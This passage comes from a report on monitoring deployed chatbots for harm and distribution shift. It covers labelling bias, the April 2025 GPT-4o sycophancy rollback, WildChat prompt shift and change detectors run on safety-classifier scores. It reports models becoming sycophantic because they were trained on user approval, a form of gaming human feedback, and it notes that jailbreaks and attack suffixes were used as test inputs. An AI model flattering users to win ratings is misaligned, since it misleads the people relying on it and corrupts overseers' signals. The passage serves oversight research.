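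Using the two together helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm but the one on the inputs does not, this suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, for example because a new strain is especially severe in children. The main martingale also raises an alarm if the new patients are much older than any in the earlier sample, because there are then no suitable records to reweight.

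The false-alarm limit depends on correct weights, which require knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become. This is feasible for the hospital because age is a single number, but it is much harder for free text. If the weights are wrong, an alarm may show only that the program incorrectly estimated the change in inputs.

Correct weights cause a different problem for a safety monitor. Suppose that more users ask the kinds of questions that sometimes produce harmful answers, while the model's answer to each question stays the same. The harm rate rises, but the weighted method adjusts for this change and raises no alarm if the earlier sample includes enough of those questions. The weighted method tests whether the model is more harmful than expected on its current prompts, so an operator who has promised a maximum harm rate still needs the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

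### Labels from flagged conversations

Zhang and colleagues prove that their false-alarm limit holds for any judge and any sequence of shifts, but they assume that people label a random sample of live traffic. Many operators would be tempted to label conversations that the judge has flagged instead. With a harm rate of 1 per 1,000, nearly all randomly chosen conversations are harmless, and reviewers would find far more harm among the flagged ones.

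In the running example, one flagged conversation in six is harmful. If people label only flagged conversations, the labels-only test estimates the harm rate at 167 per 1,000 and soon raises an alarm. The combined formula errs in the opposite direction. The judge flags 6 per 1,000 conversations in all traffic but 1,000 per 1,000 in the labelled sample, so with η at one, the estimate is 6 + 167 − 1,000, or −827 per 1,000. A harm rate can't be negative, but a program that checks only whether a lower bound has passed a limit would never raise an alarm.

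The operator can label flagged conversations more often and still get an estimate that is correct on average, if every conversation has a known chance of selection and the program weights each label by the inverse of that chance. With a million conversations a day, the operator could label 600 of the 6,000 flagged ones and 400 of the 994,000 others. Each label from the first group would then count for 10 conversations and each from the second for 2,485. A single harmful response among the 400 would therefore raise that day's estimated rate by about 2.5 per 1,000. The bound has to allow for such jumps, so the operator needs more data before the bound can support an alarm.

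Delayed labels can also distort the sample. A user who follows dangerous advice may complain within days, while users rarely report that an answer was harmless. If the program uses each label as soon as it arrives, harmful cases will be overrepresented at first. Waiting until every item in a day's random sample has a label avoids this but delays detection further. This fix doesn't work for user ratings, because the operator doesn't know how likely each user was to give one.

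## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and misleading user feedback

User ratings can also be wrong in a consistent direction. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had approved the update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It withdrew the update within days.

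### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives the fullest account of the update. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. In this kind of training, the model writes responses, the reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

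Before the launch, the update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results favoured the update. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

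Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three recalled that before the update's release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

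The dates below come from the May account and from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete, and the notes mention "subtle changes" to the model's responses |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes its system prompt late that night |
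| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The notes record the reversal |

On the Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow. Neowin quoted his post in *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

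Users complained publicly as soon as the update came out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who, as a joke, proposed opening a cafe that sold soggy cereal and got an encouraging reply. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before deciding to act.

### Why flattery raises ratings

A thumbs-up records that a user approved of a response, so it is a poor label for harm when the user likes what is wrong with the response or can't see it.

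In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic version came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of response about equally objective, so many may not have noticed the flattery.

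But more sycophancy does not always raise approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used system prompts to create four versions of one OpenAI model and had 200 people discuss policy questions with them. Ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and a strongly sycophantic one. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary version's final accuracy was 59.6% and the sycophantic version's was 8.7%. A test for falling approval could easily have missed that difference in accuracy.

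The same test might have raised an alarm over an improvement. A version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9% for accuracy under pressure, but users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. People may have disliked its tone more than its accuracy, since the prompts changed both. The ratings and the accuracy figures also came from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer.

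Ratings from real users support this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that an automatic classifier flagged because they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was far below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments, and those conversations often included signs of regret. Ratings therefore seem to capture harm that users recognise during the conversation, but not harm they fail to notice.

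Ratings had another weakness in OpenAI's case. They had helped train the update, so the A/B test was not an independent check. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, even if it has become worse in other ways.

### What detectors would probably have shown

OpenAI's published accounts give no daily figures for ratings or sycophancy, so the calculations below use invented rates. They are inferences from those accounts, not findings about ChatGPT.

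Suppose that 20% of ratings were thumbs-down before the update and that flattery lowered the share to 18%. An operator worried about falling approval might run a CUSUM test for a rise in the thumbs-down share to 22%. At the old rate, each rating lowers the test's total by an average of 0.0012, and the total stays near zero because the test resets it whenever it falls below zero. After the update, the average decrease is 0.0036, so an alarm becomes even less likely.

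ADWIN would detect the change because it tests for both increases and decreases. With a million old ratings in its window and a delta of 0.002, its practical threshold would fall to two percentage points after about 8,300 new ratings. The operator would then receive an alarm about an apparent improvement, and 18% would soon become ADWIN's baseline.

The users in the A/B test liked the update, but once everyone had it, some people complained loudly, and thumbs-down ratings may have risen as the complaints spread. An approval test could then have provided a useful warning over the weekend, although its result before the launch would still have been misleading.

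A graded sycophancy score would have been more informative. Suppose graders marked 10% of responses as sycophantic before the update and 20% after it. With 1,000 randomly chosen responses graded per day and one false alarm allowed per year, CUSUM would need about 290 grades to detect the rise, or about seven hours. If the rate rose only to 12%, CUSUM would need about 6,100 grades, or about six days, and would detect the rise only after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

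| Stream | Likely effect of the update | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of opening prompts | Little or none | No alarm |
| Share of thumbs-down ratings | A fall in the A/B test; uncertain after the launch | No alarm from a test for lower approval |
| Share of users who return each day | A rise | No alarm from a test for falling use |
| Graded sycophancy | A rise | An alarm, sooner if the rise is large |

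The third row comes from four employees who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily.

OpenAI could have had a sycophancy score by then, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for the behaviour in 2022. However, a detector that tracked only validation would have missed differences in how sycophantic a model was. In tests by Naveed and Fain, a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version both validated the user in about 94% of responses. But when they received the same conflict from each side's point of view, the mild version told both sides that they were not at fault in 41% of cases, and the strong version in 63%.

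A developer also knows the date of its own updates, so it doesn't need a change detector to find them. It can give the same prompts to the old and new versions before launch and compare the graded answers. With 1,000 answers from each version, a rise from 10% to 20% would be more than six standard errors. A detector on live traffic is more useful for changes the developer didn't plan or effects that appear only in real conversations.

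Either method needs a suitable baseline. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. A detector with a baseline from early April would have treated that version's sycophancy as normal. After the rollback, its readings would have returned to the baseline even though the older problem remained.

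### A change in the model while its users stayed the same

The update changed h, the rate of bad responses to a given prompt, while P, the mix of prompts, had little time to change, so a monitor of incoming prompts had nothing to detect. This is clearest in the A/B test, where random assignment gives both versions the same mix of users. Later messages can differ between the two versions because people react to what the model has written, but the update causes that difference.

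The way people used ChatGPT had been changing more gradually, however. OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for the company. This input shift made sycophancy more dangerous. A monitor that compared current conversation topics with those from a year earlier might have detected the shift and given OpenAI a reason to test how the model responded to people in distress, but it could not have shown that the April update made those responses worse.

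Automatic monitoring worked better for OpenAI five weeks after the rollback. According to the release notes, on June 6 the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update was less than a week old and was meant to improve the length of responses. The notes do not give the size of the increase or the number of correct flags, but OpenAI could react quickly because it was already counting flags.

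No such count existed for many of the harms sycophancy can cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When OpenAI analysed a sample, after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. A detector could not have raised an alarm about that rate before anyone measured it.

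### The case for keeping user feedback

User feedback is still useful to operators. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and the low ratings that Sharma and colleagues found alongside regret support this. Complaints can also reveal faults that no one had thought to measure. Public complaints drew attention to the April problem within days, after the formal tests had missed it.

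Feedback is more reliable when it comes from varied sources and someone audits it. Written complaints, interviews and follow-up surveys can reach people who never press a rating button, and a survey some weeks later can detect regret. To audit the feedback, trained reviewers could grade a random sample of rated and unrated conversations and check whether user approval still correlates with good responses. The method of Zhang and colleagues could then use thumbs-down ratings as its automatic judge and count unrated conversations as unflagged, because the reviewers' labels correct the bias. The reviewers' grading rule would have to cover sycophancy, since flattering answers would pass a rule that covered only dangerous instructions.

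In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more ways to test models before release. Long-term satisfaction would help if people come to regret flattery. But it is still a measure of approval, and participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI went further in its May account, promising to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to value hands-on testing more and to introduce an optional early testing phase for users.

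By August 2025, OpenAI had the sycophancy measurement it had been missing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score (lower is better) of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on live traffic, graders applied the measure to a random sample of responses and found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paid users. An operator could feed a score like this into a change detector.

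OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test results, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to score well with that grader, much as the April update had learned to get good ratings from people. Human labels on a random sample would help to distinguish this effect from a real drop in sycophancy.

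In an October 2025 addendum to the system card, OpenAI widened its evaluations again with new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year, which more flattery might have helped achieve.

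## Changes in real user prompts: the WildChat study

The April update changed ChatGPT's responses before users had time to change what they asked. But over a year, the prompts a chatbot receives can change a great deal. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured how much prompts changed on one public service, and how well models trained on some users' prompts worked for other users.

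The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to people who agreed to share their chats. Seegmiller and Preum used the first prompt and response from each of about 479,000 English conversations. Their version of the data excluded toxic conversations, so the study has no direct evidence about harm.

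### How the comparisons worked

Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts in three ways:

- **Time:** 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Each comparison trains two copies of the same model. The "outside" model trains on prompts from an earlier period, another user group or another place, while the "matched" model trains on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both learn to imitate the OpenAI responses in WildChat and then answer the same 100 test prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o picks the better of the two answers or rates them as tied.

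Seegmiller and Preum made 192 such comparisons: 64 over time, 56 between user groups and 72 between places. They ran each one with three small open models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. This took 81 fine-tuned models and 57,600 test prompts.

### How MAUVE measures a shift

Their main measure of shift is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It works in four steps:

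1. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar prompts get similar numbers.
2. A program sorts the prompts from both samples into clusters, 500 by default.
3. The share of each sample in each cluster gives two simple distributions, P for the old prompts and Q for the new ones.
4. The program compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.

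Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

x = exp(−c × KL(Q|R)), y = exp(−c × KL(P|R))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which equals 1 when P and Q are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping. The constant c is usually 5, and Pillutla and colleagues found that changing it alters the scores but not their order. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) adds that the measure needs an embedding to work well, so the score will not reflect changes that the embedding does not represent.

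A MAUVE of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the prompts are the same. Suppose that some clusters disappear, entirely new ones replace them, and these make up a share s of the prompts. The area then works out as

MAUVE = (a!)² / (2a)!, where a = c × s

When c is 5, replacing 20% of the prompts gives an a of 1 and a MAUVE of 0.5. Replacing 60% gives a MAUVE of 0.05. When a is not a whole number, the formula uses the gamma function instead of the factorial. Replacing 0.1% of the prompts, which was enough to double a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in an earlier example, gives a MAUVE of 0.99996.

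### How far the prompts shifted

For each comparison, Seegmiller and Preum took 1,000 prompts from each side and calculated four measures of shift. They also ran the measures on 72 random splits of the data to see how much shift chance alone would produce.

| Prompts compared | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 |
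| Different places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 |
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 |

The Δ-score estimates how often a new prompt is more typical of the old collection than an old prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU counts shared words and phrases. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A lower value means more shift on every measure except perplexity, where it means less.

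MAUVE varied by only about 0.01 from one random split to another. A detector that raised an alarm at three standard deviations below the random average would have a threshold of about 0.93. The comparisons over time averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so nearly all of them would have triggered it. If the detector always compared new prompts with those from launch, its alarms would probably start within months and continue indefinitely.

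Prompts to Microsoft's Bing Copilot have changed about as fast as WildChat's. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to find a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. These drops total 16.8 percentage points, so at least that much of the mix changed in six months. By the total variation bound, a change of that size could in principle move a harm rate by the same amount.

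Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the shift mainly to new users who differed from earlier ones, so an operator might learn as much from a surge in sign-ups as from running a change-detection test on the text.

Whether a test raises an alarm can depend on the measure used. When user groups were compared, the average MAUVE was roughly 35 standard deviations below the average for random splits, while the Δ-score was about three below and BLEU about one. Perplexity was lower than for random splits, which on its own would suggest that the user groups were more alike than randomly chosen ones.

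Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models' original training covered so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict. The published perplexities include values below 1, which the paper's formula can't produce, so they must be on some other scale.

### What "73% average loss" means

The paper's abstract reports large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the outside model lost to the matched one, not a 73% fall in quality. Narrow and heavy losses count equally.

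| Prompts compared | Lost | Won | Tied | Lost, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| Different user groups | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Different places | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

The published rates for losses, wins and ties add up to 97% or 98%.

If ties were as common as in the comparisons over time, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the time, so a loss rate of 44% shows only a slight disadvantage. The results for user groups and places are far from an even split.

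The loss rate measures the advantage of training on data that matches the test prompts. An outside model could answer later prompts as well as earlier ones and still lose to a model trained on later prompts, so none of these figures shows that a fixed model got worse. An operator, however, wants to know whether the released model now fails more often than it did in the evaluation.

### Whether a larger shift does more damage

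Prompts from different user groups were more similar, as measured by MAUVE, than earlier and later prompts were. Yet the outside models lost 87% of comparisons between user groups and only 44% of those over time. An operator who used MAUVE to decide which shift to investigate first would have chosen the change over time, which was less damaging.

The study's design partly explains that contrast. For a test on month 5, the outside model might train on months 0 to 2 and the matched model on months 0 to 5. Half of the matched model's months are then also in the outside model's training data, and only a sixth of its training prompts come from month 5. In the other comparisons, all of the matched model's training prompts come from the tested group or place. The matched models therefore had a much smaller advantage in the comparisons over time.

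Comparing user groups with places avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. MAUVE was 0.61 between user groups and 0.05 between places, but the loss rates were nearly the same, at 87% and 88%. However, the training sets differed in size, with 10,000 prompts for each user group and 5,000 for each place. The outside models also lost almost every comparison that wasn't a tie, which left little room for a larger shift to make their results worse.

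Among shifts of the same kind, the size of the shift helped somewhat in predicting the loss rate. Seegmiller and Preum found that both MAUVE's estimate of the shift and the loss rate tended to grow as the gap between training and test periods lengthened. California and Tokyo had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and a model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's instead of the usual 88%. But the loss rates over time had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which is what chance would produce with 100 test prompts. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a larger shift did more damage.

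The loss rates of 98% and 99% without ties are surprisingly high for models that share a starting point and imitate the same family of chatbots. A generally better training set can't explain them, because each pair of groups or places appears in both directions. A model that was better at everything would win as the outsider about as often as it won as the matched model, so the average loss rate would be near 50%.

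A few heavy users may be part of the explanation. In two of Seegmiller and Preum's three examples for user groups, the high-volume prompt is the same template for writing short chat replies. Two of their examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports. Seegmiller and Preum removed the test prompts from the training data, but other prompts by the same person could remain, and training on those prompts would help a matched model. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat over-represents very active users. Testing on people whose prompts appear in neither training set would show how much of the advantage remains.

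The comparisons over time have another weakness, which is that the matched model always trained on later data and so often had more GPT-4 answers to imitate. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, and from January 2024 it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. Some of the matched model's small lead may therefore come from better examples rather than more suitable prompts.

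The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Seegmiller and Preum trained each one on at most 10,000 prompts. The results may not carry over to a frontier model that has learned from a far wider range of requests. Seegmiller and Preum calculated each measure of shift once per comparison, so the study gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay for a detector that runs continuously.

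### Input shift and harm

Other studies provide evidence on harm. *DriftGuard* tested a toxicity classifier on later comments from a public data set. The paper's measure of overall change in the language was 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. On a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers, the measure reached 0.28, still below the threshold, while the share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught both changes, but probably many harmless ones too.

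Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, found the opposite error in models that make predictions from tables of data. On one income data set, the shift raised the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, but 12 of the study's 15 standard detectors still raised an alarm in nearly every run.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove why this happens. A change in inputs affects accuracy only to the extent that it moves data into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. For a harm rate, that region is the set of prompts for which h(x) is above zero. An input detector adds up changes across all prompts, and most of those changes involve prompts that never cause harm.

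The same shift in requests can also raise one model's harmful-response rate more than another's, and a monitor that uses only the prompts would give the same result for both. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports harmful-response rates by type of request. After a standard form of safety training, the rate was 7.1% for requests involving hate, harassment or violence and 36.2% for fraud. If a tenth of all harmful requests switched from the first category to fraud, the overall rate among harmful requests would rise by 2.9 percentage points. After the paper's own staged training, the rates were 1.4% and 4.5%, and the same switch would add only 0.3 points.

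Refusals show a similar pattern. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a fixed set of harmless prompts with a newly generated one. Claude 3.5 complied with 67.2% of the fixed prompts and 67.8% of the new ones, while GPT-4o fell from third to ninth in the model ranking.

### Using an input alarm to prompt a new evaluation

Input monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and can direct graders to the traffic that has changed. The mix of prompts is always changing, so the operator should set the threshold at a change large enough to justify an investigation, such as a topic doubling its share of traffic, rather than at statistical significance.

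Suppose one cluster of prompts grows from 1% to 5% of traffic. The operator grades responses to 500 randomly chosen prompts from that cluster, which uses half a day's labels, and finds no harm. With 95% confidence, the cluster's harm rate is then below 6 per 1,000, so it contributes at most 0.3 harmful responses per 1,000 conversations overall. In the running example, this rules out the cluster as the cause of a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000.

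An alarm is more informative when the feature it monitors has a known link to harm, and the toxicity of users' messages may be one such feature. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that chatbots' toxicity mirrors that of their users within each platform it studied. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that chatbots' harm scores rose above their usual level immediately after a user sent a harmful message.

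Language is another, although Seegmiller and Preum studied only English prompts. *LSR* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a model's English refusals that disappears when people make equivalent harmful requests in another language. If a model refuses 90% of the requests in English and 60% in the other language, it has lost a third of its refusals. Growth in that language's share of traffic would then be a good reason to rerun the evaluation in that language.

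If only the proportions of topics have changed, the operator may not need new labels. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts refusal rates for the share of toxic prompts, because any model will refuse more often when more of the prompts are toxic. An operator could similarly multiply the evaluated harm rate for each topic by that topic's current share of traffic and add up the results. This works if the evaluation covered every topic and the prompts within each topic have stayed much the same.

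Monitoring many narrow features again raises the risk of false alarms. In simulations of 30-day monitoring, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a common index of drift gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. Correcting for the number of tests reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes. Even a service with a million conversations a day may have too little data for a rare language or topic.

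When the model or the grading has changed, a new evaluation should not wait for an input alarm. In WildChat's first two months, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users'. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of June 27, 2023. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. Changing the grader can have an even larger effect. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the share of unsafe responses to one set of prompts was 97% under its own grading method and about 12% under another.

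## Watching the scores of four safety classifiers

Safety-classifier scores are stronger evidence about harm than prompts alone and less expensive than graded responses. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested change detectors on the scores of four classifiers that rate how likely a prompt is to be unsafe.

Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters, which Leong trained further on a public set of safe and harmful prompts. The others, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

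- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had rephrased
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long, harmless texts
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training
- harmful prompts with a suffix that a program had optimised to mislead DeBERTa

Leong ran every pairing of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for 800 runs in all.

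### Comparing two sets of scores

The detector uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For any score x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and let F_w(x) be the same share among the latest w scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 70% of the latest scores are, D is at least 0.25. It is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when they don't overlap. Unlike with CUSUM, the operator doesn't have to choose in advance which change to look for, but D doesn't show whether scores have gone up or down.

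The reference was the first 100 or 200 scores in each stream, matching the window size. Unlike ADWIN's baseline, it did not change as later traffic arrived. But it came from the stream itself, so the test compared live traffic with earlier live traffic, not with a safety evaluation.

Chance alone keeps D above zero. To set the threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of harmless streams of similar length should then raise a false alarm.

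### Detections and delays

All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the shift and a paired control stream of 500 harmless prompts raised no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. The other 106 all failed because of false alarms. In 68 runs the alarm came before the first shifted prompt, and in 45 the control stream raised one, with seven runs having both problems.

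Valid detections took 39.7 prompts on average with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table shows the mean delay for each pairing across both window sizes.

| Classifier | Rephrased | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
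| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Much of the delay is probably the time shifted prompts take to fill enough of the window. If every shifted prompt scores higher than nearly all the reference prompts, 29 of them in a window of 100 raise D to about 0.29. That was DeBERTa's threshold in one of Leong's experiments, and its mean delay on rephrased prompts was 28. If a classifier gives unusual scores to only some of the shifted prompts, it takes more of them to reach the threshold. This could explain the long delays of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on rephrased and Singlish prompts, though Leong did not test the cause.

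Attack suffixes took the longest of any shift to detect in DeBERTa's scores and the least time in Llama Guard 3's, so an operator can't assume that a detection delay measured on one classifier will hold for another.

### False alarms on harmless prompts

Text-Moderation raised a false alarm on 2% of its control streams, Llama Guard 3 on 3%, ShieldGemma on 8% and DeBERTa on 9.5%. These rates are not independent estimates, because every control stream used the same 500 prompts and one of the 50 calibration streams also contained them.

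Alarms that came before the shift are a partial check on the control streams' false-alarm rates, because the opening prompts of the shifted streams came from a separate pool. These early alarms occurred in 8.5% of all runs and 13% of DeBERTa's runs, compared with 5.6% and 9.5% on the control streams. The true false-alarm rates may therefore be higher than the control streams' rates.

Fifty calibration streams are also too few to set a precise threshold. The 97th percentile depends on the two or three highest values, so the true false-alarm rate could by chance be from about 1% to more than 10%. Leong did not test whether this imprecision accounts for the differences between classifiers.

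These rates are per stream of 500 prompts. A service with a million conversations a day would go through 2,000 such streams, and at rates of 2% to 9.5% it would have 40 to 190 false alarms a day. Calibrating on much longer streams would reduce that number, but the threshold would have to rise.

### What set off the alarms

The prompts before the shift were harmless, and those after it were mostly harmful. A good classifier gives harmful prompts higher scores, so an alarm in this study could just mean that the classifier was working correctly. Leong acknowledges that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a safety evaluation has stopped describing live use.

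The classifiers scored only prompts, so every score would have stayed the same if a new version of the chatbot had answered the same prompts more dangerously. To detect that kind of change, an operator has to score the chatbot's responses as well.

The long texts show that harmful content wasn't necessary for an alarm. Leong's software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms with all four classifiers, after average delays of 25 to 47 prompts.

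A quiet monitor can be misleading too, because inputs built to look safe to a classifier may leave its score stream undisturbed.

Deciding whether a shift is harmful requires labeled data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, among others, to detect shifts in images. They proposed training a second classifier to tell new data from old. People then label the examples it most confidently identifies as new and check whether the original model is still accurate on them.

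An operator could do the same with conversations after an alarm, although the labels would not come from a random sample.

### Detecting a small share of changed traffic

The main experiment changed all the traffic at once, but in practice a new kind of misuse may account for only a small share of it. If a share m of the traffic changes, the gap between the underlying distributions can grow by at most m, for the same reason that the total variation distance limits a change in the harm rate. A change in a tenth of the traffic can therefore add at most 0.1 to the gap, so a test with a threshold of 0.29 can detect it only if random variation in the samples makes up the rest.

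Leong simulated this by mixing a constant share of shifted scores into a stream of 5,000. The table compares the window test with CUSUM and an EWMA chart, both of which retain evidence from older scores.

| Detector | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421, with 55% detected |
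| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA chart | 4% | 917 | 97 |

When 4% of the scores were shifted, about 37 shifted scores had arrived by the time CUSUM raised its alarm. They were spread over more than 900 positions, so a window of 100 would have held only about four at a time. CUSUM could add up their effect over the whole period.

CUSUM might detect smaller shares, since 4% was the lowest Leong tried. But the simulation was favourable in other ways. The scores came from a normal distribution fitted to DeBERTa's results instead of from real prompts, and each detector started exactly when the shift did. There were only 20 streams for each share. The false-alarm rates also differed slightly, at 8% for the window test, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for the EWMA chart, but this should have helped the window test.

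A share of 4% is still 40 times the extra 0.1% of harmful conversations that would double the harm rate in the running example. For a single comparison at the 5% level, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/w) when the window and the reference each hold w scores. Lowering that threshold to 0.001 would require about 3.7 million scores in each, even if the classifier recognised every harmful conversation. CUSUM with perfect labels needed about 51,000 conversations to detect the same doubling.

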